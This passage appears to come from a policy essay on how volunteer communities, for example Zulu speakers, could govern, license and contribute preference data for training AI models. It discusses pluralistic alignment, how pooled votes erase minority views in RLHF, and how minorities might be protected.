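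A community also has to do more to protect its own data than the platform's promises of control might suggest. Under the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Terms of Service* (2025), the licence is between the provider and the downloader, and Mozilla is not a party to it. Mozilla can close a user's account after a breach, and the user must then delete the data unless the provider's licence allows otherwise. But Mozilla has no duty to intervene in disputes, and it can shut down the platform without notice. A Zulu project should therefore keep its own full copy of the data and its own list of everyone who has downloaded it.

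### Open or restricted release

Open release lets a student in Durban or an engineer at Google start using the data right away, without consulting a lawyer. Copies also keep the data available after a project closes, as happened with OpenAssistant. Restrictions that discourage copying make this less likely.

Leaving a language out of popular models harms its speakers. Pollard describes a Gates Foundation warning about a pregnant woman in Malawi who says that her water has broken. A model with poor language data might translate this as "thrown away water". If the best Zulu judgments cost money, a chatbot company may use translated English data instead, and Zulu speakers will get worse answers.

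The main argument for restriction is that volunteers should have a say in who profits from their work. Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on Commons-based peer production* similarly argues that generative AI lets companies turn Wikipedia, a public good, into private gain without giving anything back. Some companies do give something back. NVIDIA helps fund Common Voice, although anyone can use the recordings for free. The Wikimedia Foundation has also persuaded companies to pay for faster, more convenient access to text they could copy for free. Google became a customer in 2022, and the Foundation named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers in January 2026.

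How much a community can charge depends on how hard its data is to replace. Nobody can recreate Te Hiku's recordings of Māori elders who have since died. But a company that wants 5,000 Zulu comparisons can hire people to make them, and the earlier estimates put their pay at about $4,000 to $15,000. Recruiting and managing them would add to the cost, but the company is still unlikely to pay a volunteer project many times that amount.

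A community's best leverage over a company is its ability to withhold future data. If the company breaks the rules, the volunteers cannot take back the votes it already has, but they can refuse to supply more, and the old votes lose value as models improve. This works only if the project lasts and the company would rather deal with the project than hire its own judges.

For ordinary preference data, open release seems the better default. Fees would probably be small, enforcement is weak, and speakers lose out if developers ignore their language. The case for restriction is much stronger for recordings of identifiable people, sacred or private material, and irreplaceable archives. A project can also charge for early access and open the data later, as some software companies do with their code under the Business Source License.

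### Rules for 200 contributors

Suppose a Zulu project has 200 contributors who together make 6,000 judgments a year. If the work is distributed as it was on Zooniverse, the 20 most active people make about 237 judgments each, and the other 180 about seven each. The rules have to keep those 20 people involved without letting them control the whole project.

1. Any fluent speaker may judge answers after passing a short test. Contributors become voting members after ten accepted judgments spread over at least three months, or after helping at two events.
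2. The project registers as a non-profit association, so that it can sign contracts and hold rights in the data. Contributors keep their rights and give the association permission to share their work on the terms below.
3. The association holds the web address, a full copy of the data and the list of contributors. Any sponsor must agree to this in writing.
4. Members can propose changes to the guidelines in Zulu. A change needs three weeks of discussion, a majority, and at least 30 votes.
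5. Members elect three reviewers each year and can remove them at any time. The reviewers check test items, repeated comparisons and suspiciously fast votes. Disagreeing with the majority is never an offence.
6. A contributor whose work fails these checks first gets a message with examples. A second failure means a month's pause and a chance to retake the test, and a third means removal. The project marks the doubtful votes instead of deleting them.
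7. Three members chosen by lot hear any complaint within two weeks. Either side can appeal to the outside panel that protects the project against factions.
8. Local groups choose their own events and topics. The project shares its website and reviewing tools with similar groups for Xhosa and Swati, which are closely related to Zulu.
9. New votes are available on request for the first six months. Researchers, schools and small businesses get them free. Larger companies pay $3,000 for each year's data, or give contributors free use of the models they train on it.
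10. After six months, everyone can use the votes under Apache 2.0. Half of the test questions stay private. Contributors can have their work removed from future releases, but the project warns them when they join that it cannot recall copies.
11. A company that breaks the early-access terms has 30 days to put things right. If it fails to, the project publishes what happened and refuses it early access for two years.

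Ten judgments take 30 to 40 minutes, so the threshold excludes hardly anyone who is interested. The three-month wait makes it harder to bring in a crowd of friends just before a vote. The 30-vote minimum prevents the 20 regulars from rewriting the guidelines alone. If too few people vote, the old guidelines stay in force, which is inconvenient but does little harm.

The fee is low enough to be worth paying. At three to four minutes each, 6,000 judgments take 300 to 400 hours, so hiring people at $15 an hour would cost a company $4,500 to $6,000, excluding management costs. At Karya's rate of about $5 an hour, the pay would be only $1,500 to $2,000, so some companies might prefer to hire people at that rate. Two paying companies would bring in $6,000 a year, which could cover events and mobile data, but the coordinator's salary would probably still depend on a grant.

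The six-month wait has a cost for everyone else. If votes lose half their usefulness in a year, they keep

0.5^0.5 ≈ 71%

of it after six months. A full year's wait would give companies more reason to pay, but would leave only 50% for developers who waited. The members should also agree in advance to drop the wait if no company has paid or offered anything useful after two years, since by then it would be delaying better Zulu models for nothing.

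## Whose values the data carries

The rules above would let any fluent Zulu speaker judge answers, but the volunteers may not share the values of other speakers. Suppose a man asks a chatbot in Zulu whether his family should borrow money to give his father a large funeral. One answer recommends the large funeral, since the family can repay a debt but can bury him only once. Another recommends a small one, to leave money for the children's school fees. Both are fluent and factually correct, so a volunteer who votes for one is expressing a moral opinion. A model trained on the votes will repeat that opinion in its answers to people who never voted.

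### Three ways to handle disagreement

Pluralistic alignment means training or steering models to serve people with differing values instead of one average preference. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three versions. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable, means presenting every reasonable answer. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a chosen point of view. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population would. The table applies all three to the funeral question, using an invented split in which 60% of Zulu speakers prefer the large funeral and 40% the small one.

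| Kind | What the model does | Data it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the case for each funeral | A collection of answers that speakers consider reasonable | Presenting a weak view as equal to a strong one |
| Steerable | Advises as, say, a member of a church that favours simple burials would | Judgments from people who hold that view, labelled as theirs | Stereotyping the group |
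| Distributional | Recommends the large funeral 60% of the time | Answers from a representative sample | Repeating a harmful view because it is common |

Overton pluralism is the easiest kind for a small group of volunteers to support. Forty people who don't represent Zulu speakers as a whole could still think of most of the reasonable answers, because each answer has to appear only once. To decide what counts as reasonable, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers and then polling people on which groups are acceptable. The other two kinds require more information about the volunteers. A steerable model needs judgments from people who hold the view in question, and a distributional one needs volunteers whose views are split in the same proportions as the population's.

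Distributional pluralism is an odd goal for advice, since the man could ask twice and get opposite recommendations. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for jobs such as simulating a survey. An answer that lays out both choices seems best for the funeral question, and training a model to give one has become easier. An earlier system needed several community-specific models and another model to summarize their answers, whereas *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to produce such an answer by itself.

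Researchers have barely tested whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or social group, rather than across a whole population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria for testing this.

### How pooled votes erase a minority

Ordinary preference training is not pluralistic in any of these senses. If 60% of voters choose the large funeral, a reward model fitted to their votes with the Bradley–Terry model scores it higher by

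ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

This gap represents the voters accurately. The minority's preference disappears in the next stage, when the developer trains the chatbot to score highly. If nothing restrains the training, the chatbot scores highest by always recommending the large funeral. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same thing happens with a 51% to 49% split.

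Developers do restrain it, with the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to the model it started from. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the formula for the result:

new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(score/τ)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in direct preference optimization. Suppose the starting model recommended each funeral half the time. If τ is 1, the trained model recommends the large funeral 60% of the time, which matches the share of voters who preferred it. If τ is 0.1, the value used for β in the earlier example, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the model recommends it 98% of the time.

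Raising τ to 1 doesn't solve the problem in general, because the starting model is already biased. If it recommended the small funeral 90% of the time, perhaps because it learned mostly from English text, training with τ at 1 would only lower that to 86%. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that rewards variety and, in theory, makes the model match the reward model's preferences exactly. In their experiments, it reduced the mismatch by 29% in one model and 41% in another. Real training also differs from the formula, because developers often stop early and a chatbot can write a compromise that nobody voted on.

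Voters who don't resemble the population can turn a minority into a majority. Suppose 60% of Zulu speakers are over 35, and 80% of them prefer the large funeral, compared with 30% of younger speakers. Overall support is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

Volunteers for AI projects tend to be young (the median age in OpenAssistant's survey was 26). If 85% of the Zulu volunteers are 35 or under, support among them is

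0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.375

When τ is 0.1 and the model starts at even odds, it now recommends the small funeral more than 99% of the time. Most speakers disagree with that recommendation, even though every volunteer voted honestly and no faction took control.

A project that knows its voters' ages can correct for this by counting each older volunteer four times and each younger one about 0.47 times, which brings support back to 60%. But in a group of 40 volunteers, only six are over 35, and their opinions now carry most of the weight. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 40 volunteers give only about as much precision as 15 people chosen at random. Weighting also assumes that the six think like other older speakers, which is doubtful because people over 35 who spend their evenings rating chatbots may not be typical of their age group.

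The choice of answers matters as much as the choice of voters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that pooled votes rank answers by how often each one beats the others, as in a Borda count. Suppose there is a third answer, in which relatives share the cost of a medium-sized funeral, and 60% of voters rank the answers large, shared, small, while 40% rank them shared, small, large. If every pair is compared equally often, the shared funeral wins 70% of its comparisons and the large one 60%, so the compromise ranks first even though most voters prefer the large funeral. An organizer's decision to include or leave out a decent compromise can therefore protect or harm a minority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference".

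A tally also doesn't show what kind of disagreement there is. A 60–40 split could come from two groups with firm views or from one population whose members are undecided. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), choices between two answers cannot reveal hidden groups of voters, and finding them requires rankings of three or more. Asking some volunteers to rank three answers would take longer per item, but would be worth the time for questions like the one about the funeral.

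### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two large datasets record who the participants were as well as what they chose. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries £9 an hour to talk to 21 models in late 2023. Participants first described themselves and their values. They then held conversations, some about their values or a controversial subject, and rated up to four models' answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

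Participants agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely on whether it should reflect their own values, which they gave an average importance rating of 54. Some of the disagreement remained even when people asked the same question. For example, fourteen participants, half of them religious, asked whether God exists, and they preferred different answers.

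Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when only some people choose the model that everyone uses. They repeatedly drew groups from the American sample, let each group pick its favourite, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. All-male groups tended to pick models that suited the whole sample less well than mixed groups' picks did. Groups of 100 white people did slightly better than mixed groups for the sample as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. No model satisfied everyone, and the most popular one had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared beside three others, compared with 25% for a random pick.

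Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. Participants explained 44% of their choices.

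Its most useful lesson for volunteers is that voting cannot reveal a preference that none of the answers satisfies. A voter who wants religious comfort cannot ask for it by choosing between four secular answers. Zhang and colleagues first surveyed nationally representative samples from the same five countries, 15,000 people in all, who chose between answers written to express different values, such as religious and secular advice. Opinions varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 leading models nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and fitted only 41% of people's preferences. The survey may exaggerate this mismatch, because it offered unusually contrasting answers and the main analysis left out people's choices of a model's default answer.

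When models wrote sets of four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values. Asking for "four responses that represent diverse values" in a single request raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then had an AI judge choose answers according to a particular value, and trained models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary answers beat the originals on that value about half the time, which is no better than chance, while those trained on varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time. The same AI judge scored the results, so the experiment is better evidence of what models can learn from varied answers than of whether people would like them. A Zulu project could copy the request at no cost if its model can write four different answers in decent Zulu.

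Neither dataset helps much with small languages. PRISM's participants all spoke English, and only 1% of its comparisons are in other languages. Community Alignment's other languages are Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, which all have plenty of data. Extending either dataset wouldn't be easy. Community Alignment's participants earned $28 to $90 an hour, so at three minutes a choice the pay alone would come to at least $330,000. Paid platforms also have few workers in many countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) wanted people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to judge their models in *PLURAL*, but the platform Prolific didn't have enough workers there.

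PLURAL uses answers from an international values survey instead of recruiting voters. Agarwal and colleagues had models turn the answers of 100 respondents in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 synthetic comparisons. Training on a country's comparisons moved a model's answers closer to that country's profile in a different survey, with up to 27.7% less error than strong alternatives. This method of learning what people value costs little and draws on a sample that volunteers could not match. But the comparisons are all in English, so they contain nothing about how to say something kindly in Zulu, and they represent countries rather than languages.

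### Is a language a community?

People's values vary to some extent by country. From a person's full set of survey answers, Agarwal and colleagues could tell which of five countries the person came from 89% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But they had dozens of answers to work with. Knowing someone's country, let alone their language, is a much poorer guide to their view on a single question, such as what they think about a particular funeral. People who talk about "Zulu values" or aligning a model "with Sindhi culture" therefore overstate how much speakers of a language agree.

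Many languages also cross borders. Most Sindhi speakers live in Pakistan and are Muslim, while many of those in India come from Hindu families who left Pakistan at the partition of 1947. Some speakers in India also write the language in a different script. Anyone building a single Sindhi dataset would have to decide whose festivals and manners count as normal. Croatian and Serbian are usually treated as separate languages, and their speakers understand each other easily, but many disagree bitterly about history.

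Emigrants complicate recruitment. A Zulu speaker in London is more likely than one in rural KwaZulu-Natal to have fast internet and a free evening, and the Twi volunteers on Common Voice included Ghanaians abroad. Someone who left 20 years ago can still spot a grammatical mistake but may not know what people now say to a bank clerk, or may disagree with people at home about who should pay for a funeral. Excluding emigrants would be a mistake, but a project can ask volunteers where they live and keep emigrants' votes on contested questions separate.

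Dialect differences can bias the data even when volunteers agree about morals. Zulu speakers in Soweto commonly mix in words from English, Afrikaans and Sotho, which a teacher in KwaZulu-Natal might mark as errors. If most of the volunteers are teachers who do this, a reward model will learn to penalize ordinary Soweto speech.

An average can hide these differences. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal-sized groups in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer A. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall figure of 50%. A Zulu project that made the same error with old and young people would look perfectly accurate if it reported only the overall figure.

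Fluent speakers are qualified to judge whether a sentence sounds natural or rude, and although they will sometimes differ, a few dozen of them can settle most cases. Their fluency gives them no special authority on whether a family should go into debt, so forty volunteers' answers to that question are only personal opinions. Recording each voter's age group and region lets the project report the differences, but in a project that small, "woman over 60 from Durban" may identify somebody, so the categories have to be broad.

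### Votes, principles and tests

Votes are one way for a community's judgments to reach a model. They work well for qualities that people recognize but can't easily explain, such as a tone that is slightly too familiar. But a developer who reads 5,000 votes for A or B still won't know what the voters wanted, and can't ask them.

Written principles are easier to read and argue about. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements. The researchers then sorted participants into two groups by their votes and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement.

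Multiplying the two groups' support rates protects the smaller group. Suppose that group contains 20% of the voters. If 98% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group support a statement, it has 86.4% support overall but scores only 0.98 × 0.40 ≈ 0.39. A second statement, supported by 86% of the larger group and 85% of the smaller, has slightly less support overall, at 85.8%, but scores 0.73. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would become a rule.

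Huang and colleagues turned the chosen statements into instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", which an AI model then used to judge answers during training. They trained a second model in the same way on rules that Anthropic had written. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The two sets of rules shared about half their ideas. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

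*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring method only partly addresses this, since it does not protect a minority too small or scattered to form its own voting group. Participants also did not say which rule should win when two conflict, and the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed the rules.

For Zulu, principles would take far less work than votes. Forty volunteers could vote on 40 statements in an evening, and the results would remain useful for several generations of models. But "be respectful" means little without examples of respectful Zulu, and an AI judge that reads Zulu poorly may misapply the rule. A few dozen principles, each with several examples that volunteers have judged, would probably be more useful than either principles or votes alone.

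A company can also write the principles itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long document used to train the company's Claude models. It replaced an earlier list of separate rules because, the company explains, models need to understand the reasons for what Anthropic asks of them. Willison (2026) notes that the acknowledgements name fifteen external reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. Anthropic consulted these reviewers but did not hold a public vote, and Lawfare asked which outside groups might help shape the document in future.

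A company-written document can be more coherent than a list approved by a thousand strangers, but it can also overrule local custom. The constitution acknowledges that many people accept white lies but says Claude should not tell them. In one of its examples, a person whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not necessarily reply that nothing could have been done, but it can say kindly that things look clearer in hindsight. If most Zulu volunteers preferred the comforting lie when a parent had died, their votes would conflict with the constitution. Anthropic has a good argument for its rule, which is that an AI talking to so many people can lose everyone's trust. But Zulu speakers had no formal say in whether that argument should override local custom.

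Community-made tests require the least from developers, who don't have to change how they train their models. Volunteers write questions and describe what a good answer looks like, and any company can check how its model does. A published score can embarrass a company into improving, but it has no effect if no company cares about it. Tests also carry values, because whoever writes the answer key decides, for example, which funeral customs count as correct. For contested questions, a test could check whether the model mentions both sides.

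### Forty volunteers and GPT-4

Iceland offers the best evidence that a leading developer has used volunteers' judgments in a small language. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how Miðeind, an Icelandic language-technology company, assembled 40 volunteers to help train GPT-4. For each request, the model wrote four answers. A volunteer picked the best one and edited it into an ideal answer, so each request produced both preference data and instruction data.

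OpenAI says that this kind of training gave results with just 100 examples, whereas Miðeind had been disappointed by an earlier attempt to train GPT-3 on 300,000. The page is promotional and gives no scores, so it's hard to know how large the improvement was. GPT-4 was also a far better model to begin with, and it still made grammatical mistakes after the first round. The volunteers worked on grammar and cultural knowledge, so their success is little evidence of how OpenAI would have handled votes on a moral question.

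The Icelandic volunteers also had their government's help. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, traces the partnership with OpenAI to May 2022, when the country's president led a delegation to American technology companies. The state had already spent years funding open language data, and Icelanders supplied OpenAI with over four billion words of text and with tests that guided its work on later models. The ministry was preparing to ask the public what counts as toxic or biased language, because it thought technology companies should not decide that alone. It doubted that every language could follow the same path, and with good reason. Forty Zulu volunteers could do the same work as forty Icelanders, but they would also need someone to arrange access to a technology company.

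Cohere also trained its Aya models partly on text written by the Aya volunteers. There seems to be no published account of a leading company training on volunteers' preference votes in a language with as little data as Zulu or Sindhi. This is weak evidence that none has, since companies rarely list the data they use at this stage of training and an open licence like Aya's doesn't require them to.

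### When a majority would harm others

Suppose a young man tells a chatbot in Zulu that he is gay, and most volunteers prefer the answer that tells him to marry a woman and never mention being gay again. Or suppose they prefer an answer that blames foreign shopkeepers for crime. A model that faithfully reproduced the volunteers' values would then hurt people who had no say in the data. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to how popular they are, and Kirk and colleagues question whether every preference is legitimate feedback.

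Defenders of local control can reply that if Zulu speakers don't decide, staff and contractors elsewhere do, and they have prejudices too. This is a fair point about who should hold power, but it doesn't help the young man.

A better reply is to limit what votes can decide. A project could rule out a few things in advance, such as encouraging violence, giving false medical information or helping to persecute someone, and let volunteers vote on everything else. Anthropic similarly compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others. It is hard to decide who should write the list. A long list would let a foreign company overrule Zulu speakers on white lies and funerals, so it should cover only serious harm to people.

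Those at risk should help write it. The scoring method that Huang and colleagues used would give gay speakers or migrants some protection, but only if enough of them took part to form a group, and some could not safely do so under their own names. A project could invite them to write test questions anonymously, through an organization they already trust. It can also separate description from advice. If someone asks what most elders think about homosexuality, the model should report it accurately, but it doesn't have to give the young man the elders' advice.

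### If volunteers succeed, and if they don't

Without judgments from volunteers or paid programmes, chatbots will still get better at Zulu, because developers can use more text and better AI judges, but they would lack local values and manners. Agarwal and colleagues call regional models "fluent but foreign" because they have learned the local language but still reflect American values. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) reports that values carry over unevenly between languages with a lot of data and those with little. Although one slightly foreign answer about a funeral does no harm, millions that lean the same way might gradually change what people regard as normal. Anthropic lists the "homogenization of views" among the things it wants Claude to avoid. Iceland's government warns of an "AI divide" between languages and cultures that are well represented in AI and those that are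 not. People who speak no English would be worst off, since they cannot switch to a language that chatbots handle better.

If only paid programmes succeed, the data may well be more representative than anything volunteers could produce. Zhang and colleagues could balance part of their sample by age, gender and ethnicity because they were paying. Contributors would also be paid for their work. But whoever pays chooses the languages. Microsoft gave grants to eleven European language projects, including about six million krónur for one that the University of Iceland leads, while most African languages have no rich state to support them. Ziems and colleagues say that the clients who commission such work, rather than the people doing the judging, often decide which values count. A company may also keep the results private, which would leave a small developer in Durban no better off.

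If volunteers succeed, many more languages could have open data that no single company controls and that speakers can inspect and dispute. But judging by the Wikipedia figures, Basque, Estonian and Breton would benefit long before Hausa, Sindhi, Somali or Zulu, which together have over 100 million speakers. Even if volunteering narrows the gap between large and small languages, it could widen the gap between people who have spare time and a good internet connection and people who don't.

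A combination looks better than any of these. Volunteers could write requests, judge whether answers sound natural and build tests, since these tasks depend more on fluency than on being typical of the language's speakers. A project could then pay a random sample of speakers to answer questions about contested values. If 385 Zulu speakers each spent an hour on the same 15 questions, the results would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points, and at $15 an hour they would be paid $5,775 in total. Finding a random sample would cost extra, perhaps more than the pay, but the survey would need repeating only every few years.
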